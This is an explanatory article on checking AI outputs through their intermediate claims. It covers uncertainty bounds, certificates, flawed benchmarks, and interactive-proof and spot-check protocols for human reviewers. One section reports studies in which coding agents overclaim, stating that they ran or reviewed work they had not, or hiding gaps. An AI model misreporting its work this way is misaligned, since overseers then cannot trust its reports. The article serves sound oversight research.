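# Checking the intermediate claims of an AI output when the whole is hard to verify

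## What does it mean to check an AI output claim by claim?

Claim-by-claim checking means judging an AI output by the smaller statements it rests on, either instead of or as well as testing the finished output. A teacher does the same when reading a pupil's working as well as the answer. This matters more as AI systems produce proofs, research reports and software faster than people can read them. Eigner, Süli and Hollós report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) that OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in one repository in October 2026, and that only about 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer can check.

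Take a small case. A patient gets 50 mg of a drug every six hours, with the first dose at 8:00 on Monday and the last at 8:00 on Thursday. The ward has a 700 mg bottle. How much will be left over? An AI system answers in five steps:

1. From 8:00 on Monday to 8:00 on Thursday is 78 hours.
2. The schedule therefore has 13 intervals of six hours.
3. So the patient gets 13 doses.
4. Thirteen doses of 50 mg come to 650 mg.
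5. The 700 mg bottle therefore leaves 50 mg.

The final answer of 50 mg is correct, so a checker who only compares it with an answer key passes the output. A checker who reads the steps finds two mistakes. Step 1 is false because three days are 72 hours. Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a schedule with a dose at each end has one more dose than it has intervals. The mistakes cancel out, so comparing final answers does not reveal that the method is broken. If only the hours were corrected, the same reasoning would give 12 doses and a wrong answer of 100 mg left over.

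With that corrected version, a checker using the answer key learns at once that 100 mg is wrong, but not where the argument went wrong. Reading the steps locates the error in step 3. But reading the steps can miss something the argument left out. If the ward has two patients on the drug, all five steps can be correct and the ward will still run out, because no step concerned the number of patients.

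The vocabulary is simple enough. An *output* is whatever the AI system hands over, and an *end-to-end check* is a test of that finished output as a whole, such as comparing an answer with a key or running a program's tests. An *intermediate claim* is a statement on which the output's conclusion rests and which a checker can judge true or false by itself. *Decomposition* is the splitting of an output into such claims. The claims have *coverage* if, taken together, they imply the conclusion; the five steps lack it when there are two patients. (In training, developers speak of outcome supervision when feedback concerns only the final answer, and of process supervision when it concerns each step.)

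A checker makes a *false acceptance* by accepting something wrong and a *false rejection* by rejecting something right. A procedure is sound if it rarely makes false acceptances and complete if it rarely makes false rejections. Which mistake a checker has made depends on what it was supposed to check. If the ward wanted only the number, rejecting the five-step answer because of step 1 is a false rejection. If the ward plans to reuse the method next week, accepting the answer is a false acceptance.

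Real outputs sometimes contain a false step even when the final answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of these, 130 had a right answer and clean reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step somewhere. Checking only the final answers, even with a perfect answer key, would therefore pass 154 solutions, about one in six of which contain an error. But the researchers marked the earliest false step even if the model later repaired it or never used it, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24.

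In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied reasoning over supplied documents. Of the solutions with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer, compared with 22% of flawed solutions (24 of 107) in the physics set. They chose cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the 49.5% figure describes hard cases and probably not typical ones. They also found solutions with wrong answers even though the documents supported every step.

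### Three kinds of intermediate claim

The claims in the dosage example are steps of a derivation. The checker asks whether each step is correct given what precedes it, not whether its statement is true. Step 2 is valid because it follows from step 1, but it is false because step 1 is false. Step 3 gives the true number of doses but is invalid because it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ask that each step be correct under the rules of its field and that the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They want mechanical checks wherever these exist, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and treat the verdict of a judge using a rubric as weaker evidence. These checks don't establish whether the model actually reached its answer by the written steps.

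We check factual statements in a text against the world, or in practice against a source. A news summary contains little inference, and its sentences can be true or false one by one. The difficulty comes earlier, in extracting the claims. Microsoft researchers developing *Claimify*, a claim-extraction system, had GPT-4o write a short overview of problems in emerging markets and used a simple prompt to split it into 30 claims. Several were unverifiable opinions, such as that the problems require comprehensive strategies. The claims about Argentina's inflation left out that it had caused severe hardship. The list also included a UN finding of contaminated water but omitted the finding that it had made people ill. A fact-checker could judge every claim on that list correctly and still misjudge the text.

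Bad inferences and bad facts turn up in different types of question. In the exam-style logic questions that Pham and colleagues used, at least 98% of the errors were failures of reasoning. In questions that require chaining facts from several passages, at least 97% were mishandled evidence, so someone who looked only for faulty logic would miss nearly all the errors there.

An agent's statements about what it did are a newer concern. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files. Afterwards it typically reports what it did, for example that it ran the tests or read all the files. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan, the log of tool calls and the report. The agent writes the plan and the report, whereas the log records the calls it executed, so the natural check is to compare the report with the log.

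An agent's report often disagrees with the work it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent reported that its change ensured certain database tables would exist before the program queried them. The agent had made the edit, but the routine it relied on discarded every instruction, and the user got the same errors after a restart. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents did not read from every file, even though reading a single line of a file counted. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention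 the gap.

Checking an agent's claims about what it did gives only indirect evidence of whether the work is good. An agent may report a failure accurately or give a false account of work that succeeded. A log entry can confirm that the tests ran, but not that they were the right tests.

Most long outputs mix different kinds of claims. A market study might state that the agent downloaded the accounts of 400 firms, that one firm's debt doubled in 2025, and that debt in the sector is therefore rising. A checker can settle the first claim from the log and the second from the firm's filings, but the conclusion about the sector needs an argument about how representative the sample is.

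### How doubt adds up

Suppose a report rests on fifty claims and each is 99% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all fifty are true is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, the chance can be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

To see why, picture a hundred such reports, with each of the fifty claims false in exactly one of them. If the fifty errors land in fifty different reports, only fifty reports are free of error. If they all land in the same report, perhaps because every claim there came from one bad source, ninety-nine are. The range widens quickly with the number of claims:

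| Claims, each 99% likely | All true, if independent | All true, at worst | All true, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 60% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 99% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the theorem behind the worst case. Write U for the uncertainty of a statement, meaning one minus its probability. If the claims c₁ to cₙ imply the conclusion, then

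U(conclusion) ≤ U(c₁) + U(c₂) + … + U(cₙ).

No better general bound exists when the claims are consistent and the argument needs every one of them.

Safety engineers use the same arithmetic for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends multiplying the confidences when claims are independent, and otherwise adding up the doubts to get a cautious limit on the overall doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both rules to part of an argument about AI and cyberattacks with seven uncertain inputs. Under either rule, each input would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the conclusion of that part. With fifty claims, each would need 99.9%.

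These figures give the chance that every claim is true, but a conclusion can be true even if a claim behind it is false, as the 50 mg was. So 60% is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, not an estimate of it. The lower bound is higher when some claims can substitute for others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusion needs one claim with uncertainty 1/11 and at least one of two others with uncertainty 2/11 each. Adding all three uncertainties gives an upper limit of 5/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, but because either of the two claims is enough, the limit is actually 3/11.

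*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that a thorough breakdown can score below a vague one, because each added claim that is at all uncertain lowers the computed confidence. Presumably the same doubt was present but left unstated in the vague version. This is a good reason to use such numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument and find its weak spots.

### What the claims must satisfy

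Checking individual claims can replace checking the whole output only if the claims are stated, the checker can test each one with the means available, the claims together imply the conclusion, and the checker's mistakes on them are rare, or at least bounded.

Each claim has to be written down before it is checked, because an unstated claim can't pass or fail and can change during the check. Eigner and colleagues' scheme for AI-produced research freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an agent cannot quietly replace a claim with an easier one. The wording also has to be definite. In a small trial of the scheme, one mathematical claim had two readings, and the tools proved one and refuted the other. Leaving out a qualification can also lead to a wrong verdict. The developers of Claimify give the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization supports trade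 barriers when members break their obligations. Without the "when" clause, a fact-checker would probably mark it false.

Whether a checker can test a claim depends on the checker as much as on the claim. Someone without the trial data may be unable to check a statement about a drug's effect, even if the statement is clear. Yang and colleagues examined claims that a programming agent had backed down from after users challenged them. Even with the transcripts of the sessions, they could not settle 56 of 395 such claims, because the records did not show the state of the work at the time. A claim that the checker cannot settle should count as open, because counting it as true would hide a gap in the argument.

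Coverage can fail in less obvious ways than in the two-patient ward. One claim in the cyberattack argument is that a developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This rests on three smaller claims, that detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and shutdown at most one. Together they support the seven-day limit only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. The remedy is to state that assumption as a further claim, which reviewers can then challenge. Coverage matters for accepting an output, but a checker may be able to reject one without a list of claims, since a single counterexample or other proof of error is enough.

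If one failed claim is enough to reject an output, a checker that sometimes fails true claims will reject more correct outputs as they get longer. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of true claims, independently of one another. An output with fifty claims, all true, then passes only 8% of the time. By contrast, an output with one false claim passes only if the checker misses that particular claim, however many others there are. For long outputs, then, false rejections often make claim-by-claim checking unusable.

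Yeadon and colleagues saw something like this when they had eight language models judge the physics solutions one step at a time, with any flagged step counting against the solution. The best model, Fable 5, passed 97% of the sound solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 18%. On average, the eight models did slightly worse than when they read each solution whole. But the step-by-step mode also hid the later steps, which may explain part of the difference.

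A checking tool should rarely make mistakes, but even a known limit on how often it errs is useful, because it lets one work out how strongly a pass supports a claim. Measuring the tool's error rate on the statements it receives is not quite enough, because the tool usually tests a translation of the claim into a formula or a script, and it can return a correct verdict on a statement that differs from the original. A second system doesn't help much if it tends to make the same mistakes. Eigner and colleagues warn that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree, and their agreement is no evidence that either tested the right statement.

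## When is the correctness of a whole output hard to establish?

Some outputs are easy to check as a whole, however much work went into them. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a list that the security company RSA published as a challenge. Each number is the product of two secret primes, and the task is to find them. Factoring RSA-250, the previous record, reportedly took several months and thousands of computers. But a single division confirms Lu's result, as Hall (2026) points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*.

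Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored the larger RSA-896 using Anthropic's model Claude and idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, printed both factors of RSA-260, and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, printed those of RSA-896, so anyone can multiply them. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. Weis's factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Many wrong pairs would pass that test, but only a correct pair passes the full multiplication, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

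The factors are a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a result with far less effort than it took to find. A certificate works no matter who supplied it or how they found it. Lu claimed to have used only "good old paper and pencil", which Hall doubts, but the factorisation is correct either way.

Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible, even to someone who doesn't know how the system found it. Suppose a workshop has 10 hours of cutting time and 8 hours of finishing time. A chair takes two hours of cutting and one of finishing, and a stool takes one of cutting and two of finishing. An AI system reports that the workshop can make at most six items. Four chairs and two stools use exactly the available hours, so six is possible. Every item takes three hours in total, so the 18 available hours allow at most six.

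Many claims have no known certificate of this kind. A system can prove that a school timetable is possible by producing one, but the shortest known proof that no timetable satisfies all the constraints may be enormous. Without a certificate, a checker has to rely on an answer key, a reader, the eventual outcome or a test, and any of these can be missing or misleading.

### No answer to trust

FrontierMath is a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to measure AI systems. Experts wrote the problems and their answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites Epoch AI's later review of the set, in which an AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the institute revised 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics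 benchmarks that found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions. In many cases, scoring by the reference solution would have falsely rejected a model's correct answer.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe where this might lead. They call it the post-comprehension regime, in which existing kinds of benchmark no longer measure progress in the leading models. It has four features, and any one of them is enough:

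- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- There is no ground truth, because people cannot practically verify a reference answer even if a model proposes one.
- People cannot evaluate an answer as a whole.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

They define the regime for benchmarks, but the second and third features would also apply to a company that receives a long technical analysis from an AI system. FrontierMath seems close to this regime but not fully in it. The experts' first answers were often wrong, but people could still correct them.

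Marro and colleagues argue that single claims can often be checked even when the whole output is hard to verify. For example, it may be infeasible to confirm all of a 50-page proof but feasible to check whether one disputed step follows from the previous one. They base a benchmarking method on such disputes. They exclude some domains, such as subjective evaluation and existence claims that come without a construction.

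Without an answer key, the steps can be hard to judge too. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam in which some problems contained a misleading detail that did not change the correct answer. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points. The wrong answers had complete and coherent derivations, and the models rated the altered problems as, if anything, easier. The paper concludes that only a verified answer or an independent solver can expose such errors. That may be too strong, since an economist might spot the misused detail while reading. But someone who checks only whether the steps are consistent with each other will find them as hard to fault as the answer.

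### Too long or too specialised to review

Even when an output has a definite right answer and capable reviewers, reviewing it can take too much expert time. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade just over 1,300 AI-written proofs at the advanced undergraduate or beginning graduate level. The experts graded only in fields where they publish, and the work took more than 1,000 hours, or about three quarters of an hour per proof. Research proofs would presumably take far longer.

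Experts also miss errors. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with a background in mathematical olympiads graded 5,062 proofs. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², and p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have resolved them.

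AI judges could save time, but results have been mixed. On the competition problems of Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly judged 89.3% of proofs, about as well as the human judges. On university mathematics, Gonzalez and colleagues found several models too generous. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a planned benchmark of proof problems that its developers abandoned because the best judges were too expensive and the cheaper ones were inaccurate or favoured certain models.

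When an output is hard to check only because it is long, its individual claims are usually easier to check than the whole. A judge who can't spend an hour on a proof may have two minutes to check one step. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a model-written list of possible gaps in each proof, without a verdict, and the judges reported that the list made them faster and better at finding errors.

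Checking only a few random steps is much less useful than checking every step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains human labels for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. Someone who checked one random step from its solutions would more often than not have found no error.

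Specialisation is a different problem, because separating a step from the rest of the proof doesn't help an outsider if the step relies on a theorem that only a few people understand. It can still help an expert whose field covers that step but not the rest of the proof. Long research reports can raise both problems, with factual statements in place of steps.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

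*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer with a flawed argument. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The task is to find the fewest weighings on a balance that will identify it. A model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Even genuine coins wouldn't balance, because 3 grams would face 8, so the model's deductions from which side sinks are unsupported. It still gave the correct answer, two.

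Several groups have measured how often AI models give a correct final answer with a flawed proof. Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade the proofs behind correct final answers to competition problems. With the proofs graded, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8%, although the two had similar scores when only the final answer counted.

Other measurements vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyses 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests leading models on 32 questions, chosen because every right answer another model gave to them rested on faulty reasoning. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gives credit only if the steps are also sound, which lowers Grok 3 mini's score from 71.5% to 6.0%. The broadest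 recent figures come from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which examines 3,528 solutions from eleven models in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

| Work | Models | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 50–69% |
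| *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* | Four leading models of 2025 | 14–48% |
| *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* | o1 and Grok 3 mini | 87–92% |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models | 8–44% |

The spread depends as much on the questions and the graders as on the models. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They counted a solution as a shortcut if the model searched, guessed or recalled a formula where the question called for a derivation. A panel of three AI models judged the solutions. On 300 solutions that experts also judged, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The researchers call their rates lower bounds, which is plausible for the whole collection, but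 false alarms could inflate the rate of a model that rarely takes shortcuts.

A shortcut is not always an error. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this against the model, but multiplying the primes confirms the answer, as it would for RSA-896. An examiner testing number theory could reasonably object to the shortcut, but someone who only needs the primes has no reason to.

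Other shortcuts leave a real gap in the argument. For example, a model may guess an answer and correctly show that it meets the stated conditions, but never rule out the alternatives. A step-by-step check may pass this solution because each step is true, even though the steps don't cover every possible answer. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten types of proof error, including similar faults such as verifying a statement for n = 1, 3 and 5 and then declaring it true for every positive integer.

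Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) report in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that the gap between judging whether a proof is correct and also finding its first error is smaller for the best models. They gave 24 models 300 short formal proofs, half of them wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% when it only had to say whether a proof was correct, and 23% when it also had to identify the first error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% and 94%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the best models rely less on superficial patterns, but acknowledge that scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. The task also tests how well models judge a given proof, which may differ from how they reach their own answers.

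Ren and colleagues' results only partly support the trend. The two least accurate models had the highest share of right answers reached by shortcut, and successive GPT and Gemini versions took fewer shortcuts. But Claude Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts than its predecessor and was less accurate. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the eleven models, yet the panel still flagged 21% of its right answers, compared with 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the five most accurate models, there is no clear relation between accuracy and shortcuts. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), models got more answers right when they could run code, but their reasoning was worse on average. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how any particular model reasons.

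In most of these cases, checking the intermediate claims is easier than inferring from the answer whether the method is sound, because the fault appears in the written steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often reject a bad inference when given it alone, even though they had written the same inference in their own proofs.

However, knowing the answer can make flaws in the reasoning harder to notice. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, introduced flaws such as a missing step or a circular argument into correct solutions to mathematics problems, but kept the right answers. Nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, yet GPT-5 noticed only 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, noticed 83.4%. On an easier set, 195 people noticed 74.5% of the flawed solutions, not far below the 80.8% of problems they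 could solve.

The models often worked out the answer, found that it matched and then accepted the flawed steps. In open-weight models, replacing the internal signals of a right answer with those of a wrong one flipped many verdicts, which suggests that the answer was influencing the judgement. Some of the planted flaws are debatable, since a lenient teacher might forgive a missing step, and people did little better than chance on those. Hiding the answer from an AI judge may not help much if the judge can work it out.

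### Outcomes that come late or never

A checker can't compare a forecast for 2045 with the outcome until 2045, and can never do so for a forecast of a policy's effects if no government adopts the policy. The checker can still ask for forecasts of related events and test whether they are consistent with each other.

Suppose an AI system gives a 30% chance that people land on Mars by 2040 and a 25% chance that they land by 2045. They can't both be right, because any landing by 2040 is also a landing by 2045. A gambler could exploit the mistake by selling the system a £30 ticket that pays £100 if people land by 2040, and buying from it a £25 ticket that pays £100 if they land by 2045. The gambler makes at least £5 whatever happens.

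Other checks use conditional forecasts. If the system gives a 40% chance of a new space treaty, a 50% chance of a landing with the treaty and a 10% chance without it, its overall chance of a landing should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.

Repairing an inconsistency can improve a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. One common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and add up the results. Lower is better. Changing both Mars forecasts to 27.5% gives a lower total in every case:

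| What happens | Forecasts of 30% and 25% | Forecasts of 27.5% and 27.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Landing by 2040 | 1.053 | 1.051 |
| Landing from 2041 to 2045 | 0.653 | 0.601 |
| No landing by 2045 | 0.153 | 0.151 |

Such an improvement exists for every inconsistent set of forecasts under this score, by a theorem usually credited to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

Consistency still doesn't prove accuracy. Forecasts of 90% and 95% are consistent, and so are forecasts of 5% and 10%. If nobody lands by 2045, the first pair scores 1.713 and the second a much better 0.013. The original, inconsistent pair would also have scored far better than 90% and 95%. Cook makes the same point in *Automation and Validation* about consistency checks in general, such as checking whether a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. These checks are necessary and often take little effort, but they are not sufficient.

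Some of the claims behind a forecast about crewed spaceflight in 2045 are much easier to check than the forecast itself. A checker can look up how many crewed missions have flown and what they cost, and can soon compare a prediction about next year's test flights with what happens. The inference from these claims to the forecast is usually as hard to judge as the forecast.

### Tests that cover only part of the job

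Sometimes a test of the whole output runs in seconds but checks too little. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent for a function that identifies leap years, and the test suite tries 2000, 2023 and 2024. The agent writes a function that returns true for every multiple of four. It passes all three tests but is wrong about 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A reader who knows this rule can quickly reject the claim that every fourth year is a leap year. This intermediate claim is easier to check than the function's behaviour in every year, and checking it also shows the developer which test to add.

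Stronger methods can have the same weakness. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into collision-avoidance software. Some of it had been formally verified, meaning that its developers had mathematically proved it correct. But the guarantee held only if, for example, two objects flew at precisely constant speed and at precisely the same altitude. A formal proof covers only the statement proved, and here reading the assumptions was enough to show that the statement did not describe real flight.

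An unwritten requirement is no easier to find by checking the claims than by running the tests, as with the ward's second patient. Suppose the developer corrects the leap-year function and a historian uses it to date letters from 1500. The function classifies 1500 as a non-leap year, which is correct in the modern calendar. But Europe still used the Julian calendar then, and 1500 was a leap year in that calendar, so the historian's dates can be wrong.

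## Why can a part be easier to check than the whole?

A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball, which look the same to him. A friend says their colours differ, and he can test this without seeing the difference. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but could only guess if the balls were identical, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

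Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. A prover, who may be very capable and dishonest, tries to convince a much less capable verifier that a claim is true. An honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and each check has a known chance of exposing a false one, however the prover answers. An AI system that explains its reasoning on request doesn't automatically provide this guarantee, because it may be able to produce a fluent explanation just as easily for a false claim.

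### Errors that show in one place or in many

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to a person reviewing an AI system's answer. The main example is a conference schedule that the system claims has no conflicts. A small version might have 20 requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and the schedule might violate exactly one of them.

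An organiser who checks one of the 20 requirements at random has a 1/20 chance of finding the conflict. If each check is a random draw from all 20, the chance of missing the conflict in n checks is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 checks. Reading the whole list takes only 20. Even without repeats, the organiser would need 19 checks for a 95% chance of finding the conflict, just one fewer than reading the whole list.

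Random checks work much better on a matrix product. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but an AI system reports (4, 6) and (10, 13).

Freivalds' test, from 1977, can find such errors without recomputing the product. The checker makes a random list of zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each column. They multiply the second matrix by this list, then multiply the first matrix by the result. If the reported product is right, multiplying it by the same list gives the same answer. With the list (1, 1), the two original matrices give (10, 22) but the reported product gives (10, 23), so the test catches the error. With (1, 0), both give (4, 10) and the test misses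 it. The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it exactly when the second coin gives a one.

A wrong product has at least a 1/2 chance of failing the test. If every coin toss is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that toss from zero to one changes the difference between the two results in the entry's row, so the difference can't be zero for both values. Five rounds therefore miss a wrong product at most 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of computing the product takes a billion multiplications, while five rounds of the test take at most 15 million.

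Someone who recomputed random entries of that large product would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a single wrong one. Freivalds' test uses all the entries but combines them at random, and half of the possible combinations reveal the error. Small checks save work only when an error shows up in many of them. The number needed depends on that share and not on the length of the output:

| Share of possible checks that reveal the error | Random checks needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
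|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |

When a conclusion can hold despite some mistakes, a large share of the claims behind it must be wrong for it to be false. For example, an AI system might read 1,000 customer comments, label 700 of them favourable and conclude that most are favourable. If that conclusion is false, at least 200 labels must be wrong. A random check then has at least a one-in-five chance of finding a wrong label, and 14 checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

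Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if changing a small share of the answers it relies on, such as human judgements or facts from the web, doesn't change its output. They prove that a verifier can spot-check a robust computation's answers instead of obtaining all of them again. If the output stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers change, the number of spot checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must first send a checksum, a short summary that ties it to one set of answers. Otherwise it could adjust its answers depending on which ones the verifier checks.

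No such shortcut works for every computation. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every one. One of their motivating examples, a long legal contract, seems to have this problem, because a single bad clause can spoil it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also restricts its results to robust computations.

The PCP theorem shows that for any precisely defined problem whose solutions are quick to check, a prover can rewrite a solution so that errors are spread throughout it. Reading just three randomly chosen bits is then a useful test. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. A market study that rests on an analyst's opinions, for example, can't be rewritten this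 way.

### How many checks a person can afford

Zhang and colleagues' protocol tells a reviewer when enough checks have passed. Before the review, the reviewer fixes the claim and the records behind it, the highest acceptable chance δ of accepting a false claim, and the maximum number of rounds. The review then goes as follows:

1. The AI system presents its argument, and the reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1.
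2. The reviewer chooses a check and asks the system for the details it requires, such as the two schedule entries for a speaker.
3. The system supplies the details and the reviewer carries out the check.
4. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. If it passes, the reviewer divides the evidence value by q̄, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes this check.
5. The reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, and otherwise goes back to step 2. If the rounds run out first, the reviewer rejects it.

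A question that only clarifies something uses up a round without changing the evidence value.

With δ at 5%, the value has to reach 20. Each passed round of Freivalds' test doubles it, so the reviewer accepts after five rounds, when the value is 32. Each passed check of the 20-requirement schedule multiplies it by only 20/19, so that review takes 59 checks.

The limit on false acceptances holds for the same reason that a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning £1 into £20. If the claim is false, a check has at most a q̄ chance of passing, and a pass divides the value by q̄, so the value doesn't grow on average. This is true even if the AI system adapts its answers based on earlier questions.

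The protocol also allows for human error. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the lowest chance that the reviewer executes the check correctly. Then

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This is the worst case, in which every botched check passes a false claim. For a true claim, the worst case is that every botched check fails it, so if a is the lowest chance that the AI system gives an adequate answer, the claim has at least an (a × c)ⁿ chance of passing all n checks.

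Even if the system always answers adequately, a reviewer who executes 98% of checks correctly can be sure of only a 90% chance that a true claim survives five checks. For 59 checks, the figure is 30%. (The schedule would actually need 60 checks, because a pass from a fallible reviewer is slightly weaker evidence.)

In Zhang and colleagues' larger schedule, with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the claim would have to pass 332 random checks. The reviewer may follow up suspicious entries instead, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check, but these follow-ups don't reduce the number of passes required. If that chance is 20%, the number rises to 1,663. Going through all 100 requirements once would be better, although the reviewer's mistakes would then need a separate analysis.

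Several small checks can still beat one large check that takes the same total effort. A reviewer might want at most 5% false acceptances and at most 10% false rejections. Multiplying two matrices in full is an exact check, but the reviewer has to carry it out correctly at least 95% of the time. A round of Freivalds' test is weaker, but the chances of missing an error multiply. Zhang and colleagues compare the two for 20-by-20 matrices:

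| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong product, at most | Chance of accepting a right product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The five small checks meet both limits, but the full multiplication misses the first. In general, small checks have this advantage if the product of their q̄ values is at most 5%, the product of their a × c values is at least 90%, and the large check misses at least one of these limits.

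Each of the five rounds gets only a fifth of the effort, yet the reviewer has to carry it out correctly about 98.9% of the time, because a correct product must pass all five. Each round must therefore be much easier than the full multiplication. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is, using made-up figures for how much a person has to read and keep in mind. When they halve the assumed burden of the full multiplication, it meets both limits too. Expertise can also remove the advantage of splitting the check, because an expert may manage the full multiplication reliably.

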